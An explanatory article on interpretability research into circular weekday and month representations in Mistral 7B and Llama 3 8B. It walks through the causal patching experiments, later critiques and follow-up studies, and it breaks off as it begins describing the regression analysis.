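# Joshua Engels's causal experiments on circular day and month features in Mistral and Llama

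## The calendar questions and the circles found in the models

Some large language models store the days of the week in a circle. The models represent each day as a long list of numbers, and when researchers plot those lists along the right two directions, the days appear in order around a ring, with Sunday next to Monday. The months form a similar ring. Joshua Engels, Eric Michaud, Isaac Liao, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, all of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described these circles in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* in May 2024. They found them in GPT-2, a small, older model from OpenAI, and in two larger models whose weights anyone can download: Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral, and Llama 3 8B, from Meta.

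A plot of this kind shows the layout of the days, but not whether the model uses that layout when someone asks which day comes two days after Monday. To find out, Engels and colleagues altered the circles in Mistral and Llama in the middle of a run and recorded how the answers changed.

The paper appeared at ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference, under a longer title, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. The weekday circle has since become a standard example in the field. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) call it the canonical case of a concept that a model stores as a shape in several dimensions, although their results are evidence against part of the original interpretation.

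### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It represents each token as a list of numbers, called the hidden state, which each layer updates. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B both have 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31, and hidden states of 4,096 numbers.

Each layer has an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The attention block moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the hidden state on the last word of a question can contain information about a day named a few words before. The MLP block is a small neural network that processes each token's hidden state separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's hidden state into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's top prediction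 for the next token.

The hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, so they can't be plotted directly. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a collection of hidden states varies most. The first component accounts for the most variation, the second for the most of what remains, and so on. The circles first appeared in plots of hidden states along two of these components.

### One direction or two

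Researchers who study the inner workings of these models use "feature" to mean a property of the input that the model represents in its hidden states. The prevailing view in 2024, the linear representation hypothesis, was that each feature has a single direction, and that a hidden state is a sum of a fairly small number of such features. The further the hidden state extends along a feature's direction, the more strongly that feature is present. There was good evidence for this view, as earlier studies had found single directions for the truth of a statement and the longitude of a place, among other things.

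Engels and colleagues accept that a model's activations are sums of features, but dispute that every feature is a single direction. Any two features can be plotted together in two dimensions, so they needed a test for whether the dimensions belong together. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it into two statistically independent parts, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, such as separate directions for different dog breeds. An ideal circle is irreducible because, however the axes are turned, a point's horizontal coordinate restricts its vertical coordinate to at most two values.

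The words "not linear" in the paper's first title caused some confusion about what the circular features disproved. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah wrote that the work of Engels and his co-authors had exposed an ambiguity in Anthropic's earlier definition of a linear representation. That definition combined the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense, meaning that the model combines features by adding their vectors and represents a stronger feature with a longer vector in the same direction. Olah thought the second claim was much deeper, because most interpretability work could accommodate multi-dimensional features with little change, whereas a failure of addition and scaling would send the field "back to the drawing board".

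The circle of days contradicts only the claim that features are one-dimensional. The circle lies in a flat plane inside the 4,096-dimensional space, and a plane is linear, but specifying a day's position on the circle takes two coordinates. Engels and colleagues agreed with this reading in a footnote, and the word "One-Dimensionally" in the paper's final title limits its claim to dimension.

### How the circles came to light

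Engels and his co-authors searched for multi-dimensional features in general, rather than starting from the days of the week. They used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that learn to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Training penalises an SAE for using many directions at once, and the search relied on a side effect of that penalty. An SAE could rebuild every point on a circle from just two directions, but it would need both nearly all the time. It does better with many directions spread round the circle, each covering a short arc. Neighbouring directions in such a set point almost the same way, so grouping the dictionary by the angle between its entries should put a whole circle into one group.

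The researchers rebuilt the hidden states from each group's directions alone, which removes everything else the model was representing, and plotted the result with PCA. In GPT-2, they clustered about 25,000 directions at layer 7, taken from SAEs that Joseph Bloom had trained, into 1,000 groups. They inspected roughly 500 of these groups by eye. Three contained circles in calendar order: the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century.

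Engels and colleagues trained their own SAEs for Mistral 7B on more than a billion tokens. The layer 8 dictionary had 65,536 directions, which fell into about 2,700 clusters. After inspecting about 2,000 of these, they again found the days and the months, but nothing else that was obviously of the same kind. They say they do not know why there were so few. The method may miss some shapes, people may fail to recognise others (particularly in more than two dimensions), or such features may be rare. A statistical score for irreducibility partly supported the choices made by eye. Among GPT-2's 1,000 clusters, the days ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. These ranks are high, but a number of other high-scoring clusters remain uninterpreted.

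The circle usually appears in the second and third principal components. The first component measures how strongly the feature is active (its intensity) and also sets the circle's radius, so the full shape is closer to a cone than to a ring. This fits Olah's account fairly well, since a multi-dimensional feature that scales with intensity should consist of rays from a common point.

Mistral's circles also contain some points that GPT-2's lack. A region for "weekend" lies between Saturday and Sunday, and the seasons lie among the months, with "winter" between December and January. Position on the circle therefore tracks something about the time of week or year and does more than label seven or twelve particular words.

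Finding a circle doesn't show that the model calculates with it. A model could form a circle of months by learning which words occur together, without ever having to add four months to January. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace the shape to the text that models learn from. How often two months occur together in writing depends only on the interval between them, so June and July occur together about as often as December and January. They prove that this symmetry is enough to produce a circle in word-embedding models, which learn one vector per word, and their predictions also match their measurements in large language models. The circle remained even when they removed every sentence in which two months occur together.

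### The two tasks

Small networks that researchers had trained on nothing but modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock face) were already known to put numbers on a circle and to use the circle to add. Engels and colleagues wanted questions of the same form that a general-purpose model might meet in ordinary language, and settled on two prompts:

- Weekdays: "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is"
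- Months: "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is"

Each prompt ends just before the answer, so the model's next token is its answer. There are 49 weekday questions, from seven starting days and intervals of one to seven days, and 144 month questions, from twelve starting months and intervals of one to twelve months.

In the paper, α is the starting day or month, β is the interval and γ is the correct answer, so α + β = γ, wrapping around at the end of the week or year. If Monday is 0 and Sunday is 6, then five days from Friday is 4 + 5 = 9, and subtracting 7 gives 2, which is Wednesday. In the first prompt above, α is Monday, β is two and γ is Wednesday.

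To score each question, the researchers compared only the logits of the seven days or the twelve months and took the highest as the model's answer. The last row of the table gives the number of correct answers expected from random guessing.

| Model | Weekdays (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 (59%) | 143 (99%) |
| Mistral 7B | 31 (63%) | 125 (87%) |
| GPT-2 | 8 (16%) | 10 (7%) |
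| Random guessing | 7 (14%) | 12 (8%) |

Oddly, Llama is nearly perfect on months but misses two weekday questions in five. This gap probably doesn't generalize to other Llama models. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) reports 86% for a Llama model, 59% for a Mistral model and 77% for a Qwen model on almost the same 49 weekday prompts. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) worded the questions differently ("What day is three days after Friday?") and tested the slightly later Llama 3.1 8B. It scored 92% on weekdays and 82% on months, so months were harder for it than weekdays.

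Mistral's wrong answers are usually close to the correct ones. Of its 18 wrong weekday answers, 13 are one day early and the other five are two to four days early. For example, when asked for five days from Friday, it answers Tuesday instead of Wednesday. If it had picked at random among the six wrong days, about three of the 18 would have been one day early. The pattern is stronger for months, where 17 of 19 wrong answers are one month early. These errors suggest a calculation that is off by one step rather than random guessing.

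Most of Mistral's weekday errors occur at long intervals. It makes no mistakes at intervals of one or two days but gets all seven questions wrong at seven days, where the right answer is the day named in the question. Length does not fully explain the errors, though, because intervals of seven and eleven months account for 13 of the 19 errors on the month questions, while intervals of eight and nine months produce none.

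Llama's weekday errors look different. All 20 of its wrong answers are Tuesday (eleven times), Thursday (seven) or Wednesday (two), and more than half come from questions that start on Thursday or Friday. For example, it gives Tuesday as the day after Thursday. These errors look more like a bias towards a few words than faulty arithmetic. That may help explain why Llama's weekday results are sometimes weaker or noisier than the rest.

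### Why a picture was not enough

The circle is present in both larger models while they process these questions. Engels and colleagues took the hidden states on the α token, the word "Monday" or "January" itself, and plotted their top two principal components. The days or months form a ring at many layers but not all. Clear examples are layer 30 of Mistral for days and layer 5 of Llama for months. The interval also affects these plots, because the model processes it before the α token.

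GPT-2 has circles for days and months as clear as any in the paper, but it answers the calendar questions no better than chance. Finding a circle in Mistral or Llama is therefore poor evidence that either model uses it to do the arithmetic.

Mistral and Llama also fail when the same problems appear as bare arithmetic, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7) ≡". Engels and colleagues report trivial accuracy for both models, and Feucht and colleagues found the same inability in Llama 3.1 8B for sums modulo 7, 12 and 24. The models therefore don't work out that four months from January is May by applying a general skill at modular arithmetic. Their ability depends on the question being about days or months, and the circle on the α token is an obvious candidate explanation. But a model might instead have memorised many of the 144 month answers, or it might turn the month into a number, add in the ordinary way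 and turn the sum back into a month. The plots look the same in all of these cases, so telling them apart requires changing the circle and checking whether the answer changes accordingly.

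## Swapping one day for another inside the circle

Activation patching is a common way to test whether a model uses some part of a hidden state. A researcher runs the model on one question, replaces part of a hidden state with the matching part from a run on another question, and then runs the remaining layers. If the answer changes to suit the other question, the replaced part influenced it. Engels and colleagues adapted this method to change only the starting day's position on the circle.

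### Fitting the circular probe

They worked on one layer at a time. For the weekday task, they ran the 49 questions through the model and collected the hidden states on the α token. They then used PCA to reduce each state from 4,096 numbers to its first five components.

The reduction guards against overfitting. A linear map from 4,096 numbers could send 49 states to almost any positions on a circle, even with the days in a scrambled order. After the reduction, the map goes from five numbers to two, so it has only ten adjustable entries for placing all 49 states.

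This second map is the circular probe. To fit it, the researchers gave each day an ideal point on a circle of radius 1. With Monday as 0 and Sunday as 6, the ideal point for the starting day α is:

circle(α) = (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

Monday therefore lies at (1, 0), and each later day is a seventh of a turn further round. For months, 12 replaces 7. The probe P is the matrix, with two rows and five columns, that brings the hidden states closest to their ideal points by least squares:

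P = the P′ that minimises Σⱼ ‖P′Wxⱼ − circle(αⱼ)‖²

Here xⱼ is the hidden state for question j, and W is the matrix that converts it into its five components. For each question, the formula squares the distance between the probe's output and the day's ideal point. The best probe has the smallest sum of these squares.

Feucht and colleagues later fitted the same kind of probe to Llama 3.1 8B, also within five components, and recovered the circle on the α token consistently across the model's layers.

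### Writing in a different day

Suppose the prompt is "Two days from Monday is" and the patch should turn Monday into Thursday. Thursday is day 3, so its ideal point on the circle is (−0.90, 0.43). The patch leaves the prompt unchanged but moves the state's position on the circle from about (1, 0) to exactly that point, and the model then runs its remaining layers. If the model takes the starting day from the circle, its answer should change from Wednesday to Saturday, two days after Thursday.

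Engels and his co-authors used only the label for Thursday, the number 3, which fixes the two coordinates. Ordinary patching would instead copy part of a hidden state from a run on "Two days from Thursday is", along with anything else stored in that part.

They also replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the questions (mean ablation). They did this because the model might also store the starting day in other directions, where "backup" circuits could still read Monday and interfere with the patch. Averaging removes any such trace of Monday. It also removes any information about the interval at the α token, but the model can still get that from the word "Two" earlier in the prompt.

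The complete patch is:

new state = x̄ + WᵀP⁺(circle(α′) − PWx̄)

In this formula, x̄ is the average hidden state and α′ is the target day. The bracketed term is the step from the average state's position to the target's ideal point. P⁺, the pseudoinverse of P, gives the smallest change in the five components that produces this step, and Wᵀ converts that change back into 4,096 numbers. Applying the probe to the new state gives exactly circle(α′).

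The printed equation mistakenly has x̄ in place of the PWx̄ shown above. The average x̄ is a list of 4,096 numbers, so it can't be subtracted from a list of two until W and P have been applied to it. The corrected term should be small anyway, because each day occurs equally often and the seven ideal points average to the centre of the circle.

The formula does not depend on the original question, so at a given layer, every question the researchers patched to Thursday received the same 4,096 numbers on its α token, whether it started from Monday or Sunday.

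### Patches and comparisons

Each of the 49 weekday questions has six other possible starting days, giving 49 × 6 = 294 patches. Each of the 144 month questions has eleven other possible starting months, giving 144 × 11 = 1,584 patches. Engels and colleagues ran all of these patches at every layer of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

The paper describes the alternatives as "other possible values for β", which is another slip, because β is the interval and the patch changes the starting day, α. Readers can't detect the mistake from the totals, since the task has as many intervals as starting days.

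The measure of success is the logit difference, averaged over all patches. In the Monday-to-Thursday example, this is Wednesday's logit minus Saturday's, so a negative value means that Saturday has overtaken Wednesday. The researchers plotted the circle patch beside the unaltered model and three other interventions on the α token:

- Patching the whole layer replaces the entire hidden state with the one from the target question. This serves as an upper bound on what the circle patch could achieve.
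- Patching the five components copies only those components from the target question's run and leaves the rest of the original state in place.
- Mean-ablating the whole layer replaces the entire hidden state with the average over all questions.

Every pair of starting days occurs in both directions, for example Monday to Thursday and Thursday to Monday. If an intervention erased the starting day without replacing it, the differences would cancel and the average would be zero. If it swapped the days perfectly, the average would equal the unaltered model's average with the sign reversed. A result near zero therefore means that the intervention removed the starting day but did not insert the new one.

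### How the answers changed

In the early layers of both models, patching the circle had almost the same effect as patching the whole layer on both tasks. Patching the circle was also usually more effective than patching the five components. Engels and colleagues concluded that the circles are "causally implicated" in computing the answer, especially for weekdays.

The effect fades around layers 15 to 17, by which point the model has copied the starting day to the final token.

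The circle patch works almost as well as patching the whole layer, which is the strongest part of this result. The whole-layer patch supplies 4,096 numbers from a real run on the target question, while the circle patch supplies an average state and two coordinates from a trigonometric formula. If the model's answer had depended on much else about Thursday from that token, the circle patch should have done much worse.

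The comparison with the five components is harder to interpret because the circle patch replaces the rest of the hidden state with an average, while the five-component patch leaves it unchanged, including any remaining trace of Monday. A fairer comparison would have copied the five components and replaced the rest with an average.

The averages also include questions that the models get wrong, and even a perfect patch can only make a model behave as it does on the target question. Llama answers "Two days from Thursday is" with Tuesday, so a perfect swap from Monday to Thursday should make it answer Tuesday rather than Saturday, the correct day. Saturday's logit might still rise above that of Wednesday, the answer to the original question, but the score would be a poor guide to whether the swap had worked.

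The paper's appendix lists each model's wrong answers, so it is possible to count the patches for which the model answers both the original and the target question correctly:

| Model | Weekday patches | Month patches |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 152 of 294 (52%) | 1,242 of 1,584 (78%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 100 of 294 (34%) | 1,562 of 1,584 (99%) |

Only a third of Llama's weekday patches connect two questions that the model can answer. The wrong answers probably don't bias the comparison in favour of the circle, since they affect the whole-layer patch as well, but they make the weekday averages harder to interpret. The paper doesn't report separate results for correctly answered questions, or how often the target answer ranked first after a patch.

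The error bars on the averages are probably too narrow. Engels and colleagues calculated 96% intervals from the standard deviation and the number of patches, which treats all 294 weekday results as independent. But the patched state depends only on the target day, so seven target days and seven intervals give only 49 substantially different runs at each layer. The six results from each run differ mainly in which original answer the researchers compared with the target.

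### Using the plane from the sparse autoencoder

Engels and colleagues fitted the probe to find a circle and then tested it on the same questions, so the fitting itself might have produced the circle. To address this, they repeated the weekday experiment in Mistral with the plane that their SAE had already identified at layer 8.

They projected the hidden states from the weekday questions onto this plane and found that the days again formed a circle. They then fitted a circular probe within the plane and used it for the same kind of patch. The table shows the average logit differences that they report for layers 8 and 6:

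| Probe | Patch at layer 8 | Patch at layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the weekday questions at layer 8 | −2.58 | 0.029 |
| Fitted within the SAE plane at layer 8 | −2.01 | −2.32 |

At layer 8, the SAE plane's effect is about a fifth smaller than the ordinary probe's, but still large. The average logit difference is −2.01 for the SAE plane and −2.58 for the probe. Since a difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, the target answer was typically about seven times as probable as the original one with the SAE plane, and about thirteen times as probable with the probe.

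This largely answers the sceptic. The SAE learned its directions from general text and instruction data, without labels for the days and without the calendar task as its goal. The plane was therefore fixed before the researchers fitted anything to the 49 questions. Fitting a probe inside the plane can rotate, stretch, skew or reflect it, but cannot put the days in order around the centre if they were out of order to begin with.

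The layer 6 results are more surprising. Neighbouring layers should represent the days in similar ways, so a probe that has found the model's own directions should also work two layers earlier. The SAE probe had an even larger effect at layer 6 than at layer 8. The ordinary layer 8 probe's effect at layer 6 was only 0.029, close to the zero expected from erasing the starting day. Engels and his co-authors suggest that the SAE may have found "more 'true' (or at least more robust)" features than their own probing method.

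This also counts slightly against the main experiment. The ordinary probe evidently relied on some directions that matter at layer 8 but not at layer 6, so its plane is not exactly the model's weekday plane. For the main results, the researchers fitted a new probe at every layer, so no probe had to transfer between layers. The SAE check covers only Mistral, weekdays and layers 6 to 10, and the researchers chose the cluster by eye because it looked circular.

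### Sufficient, but perhaps not necessary

The circle is sufficient in the sense that it carries enough information about the starting day to steer the model's answer when the rest of the hidden state is averaged out. The experiment does not establish that the circle is necessary, because an unaltered hidden state may also represent "Monday" outside the circle, and the model may normally use that information too.

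The five-component patch also moves the state round the circle, because it copies five components from the Thursday question and the circle's plane lies within them. Its effect was weaker, most likely because the rest of the state still contained Monday and later layers used it.

Engels and colleagues describe a stricter standard in an appendix on alternative definitions. If x is the original hidden state, x′ is the state from another question and Q is the projection onto some subspace, the patched state is:

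(I − Q)x + Qx′

A stricter definition of a feature requires swapping only the part of the activation inside the subspace for the same part from another question. The subspace qualifies only if the model then always gives its answer to the other question. The researchers preferred their statistical definition because the stricter one requires a particular set of prompts, so it cannot be used for an open-ended search. They do not report whether the circle meets the stricter standard, and the five-component result makes it doubtful that the circle would fully meet it.

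Other researchers have since altered the starting day or month without averaging out the rest of the state. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* subtracts one month's average state from another's and adds the difference to the α token. This shifted the answers in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models when applied in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers. The result confirms that the α token matters even when the rest of the state isn't averaged out. However, it doesn't isolate the circle, because the added difference can involve every dimension of the hidden state.

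In Llama 3.1 8B, Feucht and colleagues used a swap of the same form as the stricter standard. They trained a search for small subspaces, of up to eight dimensions for days and months, that would transfer the starting day or month between questions. Just before the MLP block of layer 18, the model gave the expected answer after more than 95% of these swaps. A small subspace can therefore come close to the standard, but theirs was on the final token, and they did not require it to be a circle.

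The direct test of whether the model needs the circle would be to set the state's two circle coordinates to their average and leave all the other information in place. The model would need the circle if it could then no longer answer, and would have another source for the starting day if it still could. Mean-ablating the whole layer can't distinguish these cases, because it removes every source on that token. The paper does not report a test that erases the circle alone.

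The paper also reports no control with the days in a shuffled order. This control would fit the probe to a false circle, with Monday between Thursday and Saturday, for example, and repeat the patches. The average positions of seven days span at most six dimensions, and the ordinary probe can use any plane within five, so it might fit a false order fairly well. Patches along the false circle might then also change the answers. If they did, the main experiment would show that the five components contain the starting day, but not that calendar order matters. The SAE plane reduces this concern for Mistral's weekdays, since its order was fixed in advance. The concern is also smaller for months, because twelve positions can span eleven dimensions, which makes a false order harder to fit within five.

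Even with the days in the right order, the weekday patches only place the state at one of seven points. A model that treated those points as separate labels and looked up the answer for each label and interval could respond in the same way as one that calculated with angles.

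## Testing points off the circle and between the days

Engels and colleagues also patched in positions that do not belong to any day, at layer 5 of Mistral on the weekday questions. They used the same patching formula as before but replaced the target day's point with (r cos θ, r sin θ), where r is the distance from the centre of the circle and θ is the angle. They tried 21 radii, from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, and 100 evenly spaced angles, and recorded which day had the highest logit after each patch.

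### A map of the winning answers

Engels and his co-authors made one map for each of four intervals, from two to five days, and coloured every point by Mistral's top answer. They concluded that Mistral encodes the starting day in the angle. For a two-day interval, this means that points in Monday's direction give Wednesday and points in Tuesday's direction give Thursday, even at radii that the original swaps never used.

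The two-day map is the easiest to interpret because Mistral answers all seven two-day questions correctly. It gets only two of the five-day questions right, and the paper's list of errors shows that it never answers Monday or Wednesday. A five-day map that matched Mistral's answers exactly would therefore have five colours instead of seven, with Tuesday and Thursday each covering two starting days.

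The maps record only the winning answer at each point, so they can't show whether the model treats the angle as a continuous quantity. Suppose each answer's score changed smoothly with the angle, in proportion to cos(θ − θ_d), where θ_d is the angle of the starting day that leads to that answer. Monday is at 0° and Tuesday at about 51°, so the lead of Monday's answer over Tuesday's would shrink steadily and reach zero at about 26°, where the colour changes. If the model instead sorted every angle into one of seven bins and looked up the answer, the lead would stay constant up to 26° and then flip. Both cases would produce the same map, and distinguishing them would require measuring the size of the lead.

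### Early and late in the day

In the earlier plots, the days clustered at the corners of a heptagon, with almost nothing in between. Engels and his co-authors used a different approach to look for evidence that the circle represents time as a continuous quantity. If it does, a time late on Monday should lie partway towards Tuesday.

Engels and his coauthors gave Mistral short phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", for all seven days. The modifier comes before the day, so it can affect the day's hidden state. They plotted the layer 30 hidden states in the plane of the top two principal components of the states for the plain day names. The "very early" points lay towards the previous day and the "very late" points towards the next one. "Morning" and "evening" gave similar results.

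This observation shows that the wording moves the point, but without an intervention it does not show that anything later in the model uses the movement. Layer 30 is also the second-to-last layer, so little computation remains that could use it. The researchers did not report the size of the shifts or try modifiers unrelated to time, and both omissions turned out to matter.

### Steering along a curve through the answers

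In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues moved hidden states in Llama 3.1 8B through the gaps between days and measured the full set of output probabilities. They used questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?"

Their curve differs from the circle that Engels and colleagues patched. They worked at layer 28 on the last token, where the model is about to answer, and grouped the questions by answer, so "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both contribute to the average state for Wednesday. They reduced the states to 64 principal components and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages.

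They built a second curve from the model's outputs, each of which was a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens combined. The average outputs for the seven answers also form a ring in calendar order, because the model gives most of the probability to one day and much of the rest to its neighbours.

The researchers then compared distances on the two curves. The table gives the correlation between how far apart two hidden states are and how far apart their corresponding outputs are along the output curve.

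| How the distance between hidden states is measured | Weekdays | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Along the curve | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| In a straight line | 0.89 | 0.53 |

The high correlations along the curve provide little evidence about the stretches between days, because any two closed curves that pass through the same days in the same order, with similar spacing, will have closely matching distances. The match may also be looser in other models. The forum post *CLT features sharpen the cyclical day of week manifold* (2026) repeated the curve fitting in Google's small Gemma-2-2b model and again found the days in order, but the distances between neighbouring days ranged from about 5% to 25% of the loop in the hidden states, and only from 10% to 18% in the outputs.

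The steering experiment is better evidence. For every pair of days, Wurgaft and his co-authors moved the model's state from one day's average to the other's in 50 steps and averaged the outputs over 16 questions. Along the curve, probability passed smoothly from each day to the next, as from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. Along a straight line, which cuts across the inside of the ring, it jumped between days that are not neighbours. Near the middle of some straight paths, non-day tokens together were more probable than any single day. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a plain-language account of the work by the AI company Goodfire, describes the same off-target outputs on a path from Monday to Friday.

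Wurgaft and colleagues also measured how far the outputs strayed from the curve of normal outputs. The total deviation was 0.34 for curved weekday paths and 0.93 for straight ones, and 0.36 and 1.09 for months. The comparison isn't quite even, because curved steering changed only the 64 components of each question's state, whereas straight-line steering replaced the entire state. Some of the strange outputs may come from that replacement rather than from the straightness of the path.

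Searching in the opposite direction avoids part of this problem. The researchers started from a smooth sequence of outputs and used an optimiser to find hidden states that would produce it. The search began from a straight line, but the path it found bent towards the fitted curve. On a measure where 1 is a perfect match to the curve, the weekday paths scored 0.77 on average, compared with 0.42 for straight lines.

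### Seven stable regions

Gupta and colleagues reached a different conclusion in October 2026. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, and intervened much earlier, on the day's own token at layer 2.

Their test builds on work by Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), who found in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* that hidden-state space has regions where a small change barely affects the output, separated by boundaries where the output changes abruptly. If the model has seven separate weekday states, each should lie in its own stable region, and small changes in the gaps between them should affect the output more. If the states form a continuous ring, equal steps should have roughly equal effects all the way round.

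Gupta and her co-authors put each of the seven days into 20 ordinary sentences, such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They avoided calendar questions for the main test because such questions push the model to name a day, which could by itself make the response look discrete. The seven days account for about 74% of the next-token probability after a calendar question, but only 2% after these sentences.

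They fitted a closed curve through the average states for the seven days, moved the day's state around it in equal steps, and measured the effect at the end of the sentence. In Llama, the output changed little near each day and quickly between days. This contrast grew from layer to layer, so it did not arise only at the final conversion into probabilities.

They then calculated the sensitivity directly, as the rate at which the late hidden state changes when the early one moves slightly, on a grid covering the ring, its interior and some of the space outside it. Llama's sensitivity was lowest at the seven days, and the low regions stretched outwards from each day like the spokes of a wheel, hence the paper's title. This agrees with the earlier sweep, in which the answer depended on the angle rather than the radius. It also shows how sensitive the model is at each point, which a map of the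 winning days does not.

The next table shows how many times more sensitive each model is between the days than at them.

| Model | Moves along the ring | All directions combined |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.71 | 1.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.68 | 1.30 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.34 | 1.01 |

The effect is large for moves around the circle in Llama and Mistral, the two model families that Engels and his co-authors patched. It is much smaller when all directions count equally, and it is only weak in GPT-2 XL.

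The steps might come from the output vocabulary, which has tokens for Monday and Tuesday but nothing in between. Gupta and her co-authors removed the weekday tokens from the output and measured again. The effect shrank considerably, but the seven peaks remained.

### Looking for something between the days

The sensitive gaps between days could still have a meaning, so the researchers looked for inputs that would place a state in them. They began with the time of day, using sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}." Early times shifted the day's point towards the previous day and late times towards the next, as in the 2024 plots. But the largest shift was 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. If the ring worked like a seven-day clock, with each day's point at noon, a time close to midnight should move the point by more than 20°.

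Words unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of about the same size. Almost all (99.8%) of the variation between clock times lay outside the weekday plane.

The researchers also tested whether the model uses the small shift within the plane. They took 84 prompts that stop just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", and moved the state on "Wednesday" up to halfway towards a neighbouring day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. They then made changes of the same size along the direction that separates "early" from "late" sentences, after removing the part that runs along the ring. This moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The day's token therefore carries information about the time of day that the model uses, but that information lies along a direction off the ring. This is strong evidence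 against the interpretation Engels and colleagues suggested for their early and late points.

When a sentence was uncertain between two days, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the model's states stayed close to one day's spoke rather than falling between the two, as they might if the model represented doubt as an intermediate point. The states moved inwards as the two days became more equally likely, and at an even split they were 21–27% closer to the centre than when the day was certain. The result is clearest for days two or three apart, because the spokes of neighbouring days are too close together to separate cleanly.

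Finally, the researchers examined nearly 33,000 excerpts of web text that ended in the name of a day. The points for each day were widely scattered. To find out why, and whether they filled the gaps between the days, the researchers swapped the other six days into each excerpt. The preceding text mostly shifted all seven points together, without turning the ring. After the researchers subtracted this common shift, the scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius, and seven distinct clusters remained.

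The researchers read the state only on the last word of each excerpt, which was always the name of a day. The test therefore did not cover "weekend", which Engels and his co-authors had found between Saturday and Sunday in Mistral, or the seasons, which they had found among the months. These words show that the gaps between days or months are not always empty, but "weekend" could be an eighth separate state rather than a point on a continuous scale.

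### Why the layer matters

The smooth and step-like results are compatible because they come from different depths in the model. Llama has only three layers left after layer 28, so a small change in the hidden state there causes a small change in the logits, and probability shifts gradually from one day to the next. After layer 2, another 29 layers process the altered state, and they can move a point between Monday and Tuesday towards one day or the other.

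*Activation plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) had already measured this effect in GPT-2 Large. When the states of two different words were blended, each additional layer between the change and the measurement made the stable regions flatter and the boundaries sharper. Holding the attention blocks' output constant made little difference, but doing the same to the MLP blocks removed the stable regions.

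Gupta and her co-authors also repeated their test on the calendar questions that Wurgaft and his co-authors had used. Steering the starting day at layer 2 gave a stepped response, and steering the last token at layer 28 gave a smooth one, so the choice of prompt does not explain the disagreement. This check changes the token as well as the layer, so it compares the starting day with the answer. That is hard to avoid, because steering the starting day has no effect by layer 22, and steering the last token has none before layer 18. The GPT-2 Large experiment varied only the layers, which makes depth the more likely explanation.

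The patches in Mistral and Llama worked best in the early layers, so the early ring is the relevant one, and the evidence there favours seven separate states. The smooth steering at layer 28 shows only that the model's answers shift gradually when someone moves a nearly finished answer.

Gupta and her co-authors are fairly cautious about their result. Researchers do not yet know what causes stable regions, or whether low sensitivity reliably marks the states that a model normally produces. The high sensitivity between days could also depend on how the team drew the curve, since only its seven fixed points come from real sentences. The team studied only the days of the week, which are discrete, and a continuous concept such as colour might behave differently.

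None of this contradicts the finding that swapping one day for another changes the answer. In the repeat on calendar questions, moving the starting day's state to another day's average gave the correct answer for the new day about 70% of the time up to layer 14, compared with about 14% by chance. Like the month swaps in *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, this confirms that the day's token has a causal role, but it doesn't isolate the circle's effect.

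## From the starting day to the answer

The swaps showed that the starting day's token influences the answer, but not how the model gets from "Monday" and "Two" to "Wednesday." To find out, Engels and colleagues patched one attention or MLP block at a time.

### The route through the layers

The researchers used 40 pairs of questions. Half of the pairs shared a starting day but had different intervals, and the other half shared an interval but had different starting days. For each pair, the researchers ran the model on one question but replaced the output of one block, at one token, with the corresponding output from its run on the other question. They then measured how far this moved the logits towards the other question's answer, where 0% means no effect and 100% means a complete shift.

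The MLP blocks matter first on the tokens for the starting day and the interval. Around layers 15 to 17, attention copies the information to the last token, where further MLP blocks produce the answer. Earlier research found a similar route for ordinary arithmetic in language models.

Each attention block consists of parallel units called heads, and only a few do the copying. The paper lists the ten most influential heads for each model and task. The Mistral list for weekdays shares six heads with the Llama list for months, and the Llama list for weekdays shares seven with the Mistral list for months. The two models were trained separately, so there is no reason to expect heads with the same number to do the same job in both. The paper therefore almost certainly swaps the model labels for one task. If so, each model uses many of the same heads for days and months.

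### Uncovering the answer by subtraction

The answers form no obvious pattern in a plain PCA plot of the last token's hidden states. Those states also contain the starting day and the interval, which obscure the answer. Engels and his co-authors therefore devised a method they call explanation via regression, in which they remove known influences and examine what remains.

The 49 weekday questions form a grid, with a row for each starting day and a column for each interval. The method splits the hidden state for each question into four parts:

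x(α, β) = m + a(α) + b(β) + r(α, β)

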